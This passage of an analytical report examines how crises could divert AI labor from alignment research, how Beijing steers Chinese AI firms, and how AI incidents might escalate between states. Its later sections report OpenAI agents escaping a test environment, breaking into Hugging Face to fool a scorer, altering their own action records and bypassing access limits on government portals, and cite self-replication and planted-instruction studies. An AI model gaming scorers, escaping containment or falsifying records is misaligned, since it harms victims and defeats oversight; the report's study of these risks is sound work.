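Alignment research loses three chips, more than half of what it had. The developer could instead take all 30 chips from customers, which would cut customer service by 60% but leave both kinds of research intact. A government could also require a minimum number of chips for alignment in the same order that claimed chips for defense. If the attack had also destroyed data centers, as Iran's strikes did in the Gulf, there would be fewer chips to divide among all these uses.

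### Military use in 2025 and 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports that the platform passed one million users within two months. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the number at 1.7 million at the end of June, and the department gave the same figure when it added ChatGPT and Grok two months later. That is more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel, but it counts everyone who has used the platform, however little.

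Most of this work is administrative. Military Times describes work on planning, logistics and policy documents, and says that Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't intend to use the platform's models for combat. The department told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, which usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If other offices saved that much time, they would be reluctant to give up their access so that a developer could do more research.

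Claude's role in the Iran war was closer to combat. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Officers can use it to choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. The maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that it had about 80,000 users in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

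Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, letting analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Central Command reportedly used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it used the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). CSIS says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before the system existed. But the strikes also required enough aircraft and missiles to be in place, so Claude's contribution to the increase is unknown.

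American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Even at that scale, the AI labor may have used little computing power. If Claude processed 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for every target, the total would be 130 billion tokens. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform could process that many in about a day if each handled 50 tokens a second.

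Running an existing model to analyze targets probably wouldn't displace much alignment research. The larger demands would come from searching a whole economy's software for flaws, running huge numbers of battle simulations or training new models for the military. The January strategy has projects for simulation and for AI agents that help manage battles, and it includes a promise of "substantial resources" for more computing power. The Pentagon would get some of that computing power by working with companies already building data centers.

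Human attention was scarcer than computing power in the Iran campaign. At about 340 targets a day, officers had little time to check each one, and Defense One (2026) warned that faster AI could leave planners unable to validate the data. An American missile hit a primary school in Minab on February 28 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role. A preliminary military assessment pointed to old maps that still showed the school as part of a base, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likely cause. Faster targeting leaves less time to catch such an error, whether a person or an AI made it.

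### The Genesis Mission

Trump's November 2025 order on AI for science created the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which also covers national security. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order's text in the Federal Register authorizes the energy secretary to set priorities and requires the secretary to put the department's resources for the mission on a single secure platform. In an emergency, officials would already have a common system and working relationships with companies.

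By February 2026, the Department of Energy had signed nonbinding agreements with 24 organizations for its Genesis Mission and published 26 scientific challenges, ten of them involving nuclear technology, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. Some of the challenges concern the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reported that the first group of 278 projects came from more than 5,000 applications. In October, the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million for work such as fusion and enzyme design, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

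Eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Each company sets the price of its own credits, so these figures don't show how many chips will be moved from other work. Under the Pentagon's strategy, the military will also use the Genesis platform, so in a crisis, scientists with Genesis awards could lose computing time before a developer's own researchers do.

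The Genesis Mission may already be displacing other research. The think tank IFP found that most of its early funding came from the Energy Department's regular budget, and that some of this money went to projects the department's Office of Science had previously paid for. The 2027 budget request would cut some of the office's environmental modeling by 76% and direct the remaining activities toward AI and Genesis, according to the American Institute of Physics. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Some projects may have changed only in name, and Congress doesn't have to accept the proposed cuts.

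### What radar research displaced

The Second World War is an example of a government redirecting research for several years. President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in June 1941 and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. The office spent roughly half a billion dollars through more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar for the office, grew from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 by 1945.

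Physicists who joined wartime research during World War II stopped most of their basic research, and the war interrupted the training of new scientists. In his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He expected a shortage of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955.

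The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and many of its scientists returned to universities. Their research soon had more money than before the war, but most federal funding for university physics now came from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of the war work also helped basic science. In December 1945, Edward Purcell, who had worked on radar, and two colleagues used skills and equipment from wartime electronics to detect nuclear magnetic resonance, which later became the basis of MRI scans.

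AI labor would be easier to return to research than the physicists were, since a developer doesn't have to train new students to replace agents it has moved. But physicists could resume in 1946 the questions they had put aside in 1941, and the delay put nobody in danger. If AI capabilities keep advancing during a crisis, alignment researchers may return to systems that are already too dangerous to use.

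### Six months of mobilization

The table's allocation fits into the formula for usable alignment work. Before the crisis, alignment has five of the 50 research chips, or 10% of the developer's normal research labor. During the crisis it has two, or 4%. If the crisis takes up the first six months of a 12-month window, and everything then returns to normal, the two halves yield

6 × 100 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 12 units

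6 × 100 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 30 units

The total is 42 units, compared with 60 in the baseline. Six months of mobilization have cost 30% of the year's alignment work.

If AI labor were growing, a later crisis would reduce alignment work more. Suppose a developer has 60 units of labor a month in the first half of the year and 140 in the second, which still averages 100. A crisis in the first half would leave about 49 units of alignment work, while one in the second half would leave about 35. Governments would also have more reason to want the more capable systems of the second half.

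These totals assume that the window still ends after 12 months, even though capability research has lost a third of its chips. If progress slows in proportion, six months of crisis produce four months' worth of normal progress, and the window lasts two months longer. At the normal rate, the two extra months add 10 units and bring the total to 52. The total would return to 60 if capability research lost 60% of its chips, the same proportion as alignment. The window would lengthen this much only if other leading developers, including those in the rival state, also slowed down.

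Emergency spending could also buy more chips. If alignment received 4% of research labor, the total would have to rise from 100 to 250 units a month to keep alignment at its normal output. Few new chips could arrive in time, and the people paying for them would probably want them for defense.

### Crisis work that alignment researchers could use

Some military and cyber work would help with alignment, so counting all of it as a loss exaggerates the damage. The best example is securing the models. Developers worried about foreign spies would protect the weights, restrict what agents can reach on a network and record what the agents do. The same measures make it harder for a misaligned model to escape or to sabotage research unnoticed. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis teams use AI both to attack and to defend their own systems (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission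 platform this year*). With a few changes, such exercises could test whether a developer can contain its own model.

Repairing software in power grids and hospitals helps less directly. It leaves a hostile AI with fewer systems to break into, which may lengthen the alignment window, but it doesn't make anyone better at detecting or correcting a model's aims. It also requires models that are very good at finding flaws, and an attacker could use that skill too.

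The reliability that militaries need partly overlaps with alignment. Commanders need a model that follows instructions under pressure, resists false information planted by an enemy and reports when it is uncertain. Tests of these abilities would also be useful for studying how models behave in unfamiliar situations, but a model hiding its aims could pass them. The Pentagon also wants models without usage limits that would restrict lawful military work, so its idea of reliability may include never refusing an order. Training that removed refusals could undo some of alignment researchers' work.

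Military research on how people check AI output would transfer well to alignment. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who told The National that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality" as officers learn to trust the machine. Reviewers of automated alignment research face the same temptation to approve results without properly checking them when thousands of plausible ones arrive. An experiment that measured how often tired officers missed a planted error, and which tools helped them find it, could raise the fraction of alignment work that is sound. Alignment researchers would learn much less from work on target lists, battle simulations and offensive cyber operations.

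The 30 chips in the example supply 60 units of labor a month. If half of the results are sound, six months of crisis work yield 180 units of sound work, and a tenth of that would have to be useful for alignment to replace the 18 units lost. Work mostly on model security and civilian defense might reach that level, but work on targeting and attack probably wouldn't. In either case, the required share would rise to a fifth if the military classified half of the useful results and alignment researchers couldn't see them.

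## State control of AI companies in China

Chinese officials could probably move a company's chips and researchers to military work more easily than American officials could. Most leading Chinese AI developers are private, but the Communist Party and the state influence them through party organizations, permits, investments, chip supplies and restrictions on staff. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already direct.

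### Party committees and state shares

The party's constitution requires a party organization in any company with at least three party members. In a private company, this organization gives officials a way to tell managers what they want, though it doesn't formally run the business. Outsiders rarely see this happen. In one public example, regulators closed a humor app owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in 2018, and ByteDance's founder apologized and promised to strengthen party work inside the company. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Neither event shows how much party organizations influence AI research.

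The state can also buy a small stake that carries special rights. A state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, gave the state better terms than other investors. The others had to put their money into a partnership run by Liang, without voting rights, and couldn't sell for five years. The national AI investment fund bought its shares directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Reuters, which reported these terms, couldn't verify them independently.

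The fund's stake was probably small. The round raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang reportedly put in $2.96 billion, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were considering $2.22 billion between them. If they invested that much, about $2.2 billion was left for everyone else, enough to buy at most about 4.5% of the company. The fund couldn't outvote Liang with a stake that size, but he needs permits and chips, which gives him other reasons to listen to a state shareholder. More state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

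### Permission to launch a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should check that a model refuses to answer at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political.

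China's registration rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could automate its AI research without registering the system it used. Officials who wanted to prevent an intelligence recursion would need some other means, such as control over chips.

The regulator can also investigate companies whose services are already running. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of sending their users' requests to Claude and collecting its answers as training data. *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (Bai, 2026) reported that the regulator summoned all seven companies 12 days later. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, the regulator then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and sent officials to interview their executives and staff. Officials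 feared that police, military and company data had reached an American developer. They hadn't announced a penalty by September 24.

### Chips and data centers

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A private developer that rents computing power from such a data center would have to adapt its software to Chinese chips.

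Beijing's influence over imported chips is harder to separate from Washington's. The US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any by late May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). President Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases. The Fudan scholars acknowledge Beijing's caution but also blame American conditions, which included a payment to the US government and testing in the United States that raised Chinese fears of tampering.

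The ten companies could have bought up to 750,000 chips in total. A government willing to delay that much computing power to protect its supply chain might also ration chips in a crisis.

### Researchers and foreign buyers

Some leading AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to Internetua. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is not publicly known how many people need approval.

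A regulation in force since September 15, 2026 provides a public legal basis for some exit bans. Officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country who have broken export or technology transfer rules and might endanger industrial or technological security. The person may get no warning, and the regulation sets no maximum length for a ban, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*.

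Beijing used several of these powers against Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. Officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving China. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

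Manus remained within Beijing's reach after moving to Singapore. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Chinese regulators consider where a company's technology, data and staff came from as well as where it is registered. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Manus later announced that it was returning to separate management and would delete some customer data (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*). The title of a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that AI companies may still go abroad (*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*), but founders may doubt this after two of their peers were barred from travelling.

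### Military use of civilian AI

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces and military technology available to civilian industry. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI, according to Reuters. But anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so Norinco may not have needed DeepSeek's cooperation.

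A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, but the official didn't publish the evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a user of Moonshot's Kimi chatbot who was probably connected to the army. It also describes requests to Moonshot involving surveillance cameras near military sites in Chengdu, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and a soldier's use of a chatbot doesn't show that its developer works for the army.

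Before Anthropic's report, The Cairo Review had found no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved in China's military industry. It contrasted them with Anthropic, whose engineers worked inside the US National Security Agency. The newer allegations are too weak to overturn that finding, although a secret contract would leave little public evidence.

### Speed, courts and secrecy

China's formal procedures can be slower than American ones. A Chinese foreign investment review has three stages of up to 15, 30 and 60 business days, or 21 weeks in total, and officials can extend the last stage. An American review is normally limited to 105 calendar days, or 15 weeks. The US export directive made Anthropic shut down Fable 5 the same day, while Meta and Manus needed months to separate.

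The Chinese government can act against individual researchers faster than the US government can. American officials generally cannot stop a researcher from flying to a conference just because the researcher is valuable. A Chinese travel ban makes it harder for researchers to join a foreign laboratory, though it cannot make them do good work.

China and the United States differ most in their courts. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final. Companies can sue over some other official actions, but the courts are under party leadership, and a developer that won could still need permits from the agency it had sued. In the United States, Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon and could publicly contest the other. The difference is smaller for deals like the one involving Manus, because American courts are also reluctant to question a president's decision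 to block a foreign investment.

Chinese decisions are also harder to examine. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the order in one sentence, without naming Meta or giving a reason. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* made the DeepSeek investigation public, citing anonymous sources. The US government's letter about Fable 5 was vague too, but Anthropic could dispute it in public.

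### One laboratory or several

The Cairo Review lists several events that might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- An indispensable developer could resist official guidance.
- A model could enable a serious cyberattack or cause political unrest.
- A crisis over Taiwan, or new sanctions, could threaten the supply of computing power.
- An American laboratory could cross a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies with other priorities.
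- Chinese developers could move too much of their computing to foreign data centers.

If Beijing took more control of AI companies, it would probably start with tighter licensing, government access to models and control over who gets chips, rather than merging the companies into one laboratory. A merged laboratory might lose its best researchers and spend more time reporting to officials. Separate companies can also try different ideas, which is valuable when nobody knows which one will work.

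A shortage of chips is the best argument for a merger. If five developers each had 100,000 suitable chips, a merged project could use all 500,000 in one training run. But the state could build a shared data center and lend it to one developer at a time, which would keep the research teams separate. The Cairo Review reports that state-owned companies are already expanding their computing capacity.

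China has concentrated scientific work before, in the nuclear weapons program that led to its first test in 1964. Unlike AI researchers today, those scientists had no private companies or foreign employers competing for them. In a crisis, Beijing would therefore probably keep several separate AI laboratories, at least at first, and control their chips and military work centrally. This forecast is based on China's interests and published policies, which may be a poor guide to what its leaders would do in a war.

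### Alignment research in China

Chinese alignment researchers work at universities, state-backed institutes and companies. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University studies how to train models to be helpful but not harmful. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best paper award at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025, the group found that safety training can be shallow. After further training on a small amount of data, models tended to return to behavior from their original training, and larger models did so more strongly.

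In 2024, researchers at Fudan University gave software tools to two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The experiment showed that the models could copy their files and start a working copy, but it didn't test whether they could escape from a well-guarded data center.

Government funding has not prevented Chinese researchers from studying loss of control or publishing the results. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested models for cyberattack skills, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and found that none crossed its red lines.

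The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions, represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. These commitments are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center belongs to a rival government, but anyone can check its results by testing DeepSeek's open models.

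#### What a takeover would endanger

A state takeover could end the release of those open models. Foreign alignment researchers use them because they can examine their weights and retrain them, which closed American systems don't allow. For example, a 2025 experiment on how narrow training can make a model broadly malicious used one of Alibaba's models and one of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek would keep building open models. Officials could overrule him if they considered the weights a strategic asset.

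Travel limits already threaten contact between Chinese and foreign researchers, and limits on publication would reduce it further.

The state's idea of safety could also change what safety research AI companies do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and regulators use it for everything from political censorship to loss of control over AI. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions could still pursue aims that nobody intended. Officials could order more alignment research, but they might instead set a target for safety research and count censorship work toward it.

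### Chinese views of superintelligence and sabotage

Chinese official documents treat loss of control of AI as a serious risk. A national AI safety framework from September 2024 warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI was bringing risks the country had never faced. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic risks in February 2026, according to AI Safety China. That May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy research institute, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response.

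Chinese scholars can agree with Americans about the danger and still distrust American motives. The Fudan scholars describe Washington's debate as a "binary logic" of keeping its dominance and stopping China from catching up. They note that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to spread American "values" through AI rules, and that his focus on non-state actors left out what governments do. Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, wrote that China wouldn't accept "being folded passively into" safety rules that the United States had written alone. China would probably object to inspections designed in Washington for the same reason.

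Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, both of Tsinghua University, don't speak for the Chinese government. Their published remarks reveal little about what Beijing would do, including whether it would attempt sabotage, if it believed an American company was a few months from superintelligence. Sun wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, but his remarks don't address automated AI research. Xiao proposes joint exercises for AI emergencies and shared definitions of the risks. Both ideas would help prevent an accidental conflict.

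## How one state action could set off another

Sabotage, government takeovers of AI companies and crisis mobilization can lead to one another. A national AI project could alarm a rival state into sabotaging it. Sabotage or theft could prompt the victim's government to take over its AI companies and put them to military work. AI agents could also attack a foreign country without orders, and that country's government could mistake the attack for an act of war.

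A sequence like this can sound more likely than it is, because the last step happens only if all the others do. If each of four steps has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). Lowering any one of those chances to 10% reduces the total to about 1%, so governments can make the sequence much less likely without preventing every step.

### From a national project to sabotage

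A rival would easily notice a merger of America's leading AI developers, since Congress would probably have to authorize and fund it. The rival might not see the merger as a bid for dominance, however. In 2025 President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and no publicly known sabotage followed, though this is weak evidence because Genesis left the frontier developers separate. If Chinese officials already assume that Washington controls American AI companies, they would learn little from a formal takeover. They would have more reason to worry if the merger pooled the companies' chips and brought superintelligence closer.

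Even with a motive and the means, the rival would still have to decide that sabotage was worth the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. China didn't test its first bomb until 1964, so it couldn't have retaliated with one, but American officials decided against an attack. They concluded that it would only delay the program, and that a Chinese bomb wasn't dangerous enough to justify the political and military risks.

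A state that is behind in AI may prefer stealing the leader's model weights to sabotage, because stolen weights would help it catch up, while sabotage would only slow the leader down. The leader may also never notice the theft. Sabotage becomes more attractive if theft fails or the leader gets close to fully automating its research.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both a US national project and mutual sabotage, but only medium if AI companies continue with little regulation. These broad judgments are consistent with a national project leading to sabotage.

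The US government could make sabotage less likely by giving advance notice of a national project. It could tell China what the project would work on, where its largest data centers would be, and which steps it wouldn't take without foreign observers. This would help most if the project was limited and China might otherwise misunderstand it. It would do little to reassure China about a project meant to achieve dominance, and the list of sites would help an attacker.

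### From theft or sabotage to a takeover

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes how theft could lead to more government control. In the story, China concentrates much of its AI research at a protected site in 2026. Early the next year, American officials discuss nationalizing the leading US developer but decide against it. Chinese spies then steal the weights of its best model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage because the site is well isolated. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company most of the computing power of its main American rivals.

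The mild first response is plausible, because a government that urgently needs a company's research has good reason not to disrupt the company. But the fictional developer immediately detects the theft and recognizes that a state was behind it, and real companies may not be able to do either. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, so the story is better informed than one person's guess, but it doesn't establish how likely any step is.

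Real governments have so far responded to smaller threats without seizing companies. China questioned its developers over the suspected data leak to Anthropic, and the United Arab Emirates started redesigning its largest AI campus after Iran's strikes. A rival's attack on a leading frontier project would be a larger threat and could bring a much harsher reaction.

A government would be more likely to take over a sabotaged AI company if officials thought the company couldn't stop a second attack. They would probably also assign AI agents to cyber defense, and the rival might not be able to tell this from preparation for retaliation. A takeover that one government considers defensive could look to the other like a national project to win the race. In 1914, Russia ordered a general mobilization on July 30, and Germany, whose war plan depended on moving quickly, declared war on August 1. AI agents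 can change tasks much faster than armies can mobilize, which leaves less time to ask what the other side is doing.

The losses to alignment research from mobilization and a takeover multiply. In the earlier example, six months of mobilization reduced a year's usable alignment work from 60 units to 42. If a takeover also drove away enough reviewers to lower the sound fraction from 0.5 to 0.3 for the whole year, the total would be

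(6 × 100 × 0.04 + 6 × 100 × 0.10) × 0.3 ≈ 25 units

Putting safety work under separate command could prevent part of this loss. Congress could give a safety director a fixed share of the chips and control over the alignment researchers and their reviewers. The officials running military work would then need someone else's approval to take those chips or people. If alignment kept its 10% share all year, the total would be 36 units even with the lower sound fraction. If it also kept its reviewers, the total would return to 60. A president might still try to override the arrangement in an emergency, so a statute would protect it better than a company's promise.

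### When nobody ordered the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on difficult cybersecurity problems when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

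So even OpenAI, which was running the agents, needed a week after the peak to identify them. State attorneys general stressed in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it did so only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows roughly what an outside investigator could know before OpenAI's admission. The company knew that autonomous agents had taken thousands of actions, stolen credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. It used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, but it didn't know which model the agents used or who was behind them. Hugging Face turned to an open model from a Chinese developer after commercial models refused to analyze the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

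#### Agents on government systems

Attribution took much longer in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI didn't discover this until August, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, and told the Australian government on September 10. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Sam Altman to complain. His restraint is mildly reassuring, but Australia is an American ally and the known damage was small.

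OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. They posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online and found developer keys for accessing Education Department data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Neither agency found that the agents had obtained secret information or damaged its systems. The AI evaluator Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site, apparently by OpenAI agents. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this by September 27.

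The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce found unexpected activity on the websites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, but couldn't clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. Some cases may never be firmly attributed, even with a cooperative company and no international crisis.

#### What a rival government could have concluded

If the same agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have seen a large, coordinated operation and attempts to conceal it. They might have traced some of it to American computers. They would also have known that OpenAI worked with the Pentagon, so they could reasonably have suspected the US government. The best evidence of an accident was in the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held. Chinese officials might not have believed those records,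 especially since the agents had altered some of them.

Another attack that month shows how similar a state operation can look. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that an actor with suspected links to China used AI agents against Taiwan's government in early July. The agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Taipei confirmed the break-in in mid-August but didn't name a culprit. Some of the tools were open source, so finding them on a victim's computers wouldn't identify the attacker.

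AI agents can also go beyond the attack they were ordered to carry out. According to Il Foglio, the security group Unit 42 watched a model give up on one target and look for another without being told to. A government could order a limited cyber operation and then find that its agents had attacked something it had meant to leave alone. The government could truthfully deny ordering the second attack, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

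Strategists call a war between two nuclear states "catalytic" if a third party sets it off. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) suggests that the third party could be an AI that pays for its own computing power and acts without human control. If two governments planned to restrict the data centers it used, the AI might attack one and make the other look responsible. Even if the victim discovered the AI, it might believe that its rival controlled the AI. The argument is theoretical, and the scenario would require an AI with much more independence than OpenAI's agents had.

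### What the exercises found

RAND had already tested how American officials might respond to an unexplained AI attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible until a week later in the game, when participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. OpenAI also took about a week to identify its agents in 2026.

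The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some of these responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted military preparations to deter or preempt China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to secure computer networks. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore make an enemy of a country whose help they needed.

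Participants leaned toward more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks would follow. In every exercise, some also wanted plans to quickly develop and deploy AI for cyber defense. An attack that nobody ordered could therefore lead to crisis mobilization even if the government never retaliated against another state. Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

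The exercises can't show how often such a crisis would end in war. RAND counted 17 current or former US officials among the 50 participants, and the rest were analysts. No team played the Chinese government, so the exercises didn't test how Beijing would respond to American preparations around Taiwan. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. But all four groups treated attribution as central, which is good evidence that officials would need it early.

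RAND has run games about other crises too. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. More runs can show whether different people keep making the same choice, but not whether the crisis is likely.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In this strategy game, teams play governments and AI companies. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was important in determining who led the AI race, and unexpected crises could change its course. Because these are facilitators' observations and the game's rules influenced what players could do, the findings are more useful for identifying neglected problems than for estimating how real governments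 would behave.

Forecasts of war vary widely depending on the question and who answers it. For *Welcome to 2035* (2025), the Atlantic Council surveyed 357 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2024. About 40% expected another world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts, by 2035. About 65% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of how likely each event is.

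The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 experienced forecasters with strong records. It did not ask either group about nationalizing AI companies or attacking data centers, so the results don't give a probability for a whole sequence of escalating state actions.

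### How to stop a false alarm

The planned US–China incident channel could help only if it carried evidence as well as denials. Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI told Channel 4 News that each country needs a way to convince the other that its AI agents acted without orders. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival ordered an attack and that AI agents acted alone. Suppose also that the rival would always deny ordering the attack if the agents had acted alone, and would deny it 95% of the time if it had given the order. A denial would then lower the estimated chance of an ordered attack only from 50% to 49%.

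A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the attack is much more convincing. If the rival would give such a warning in 60% of accidents but only 5% of ordered attacks, the estimated chance of an ordered attack falls to

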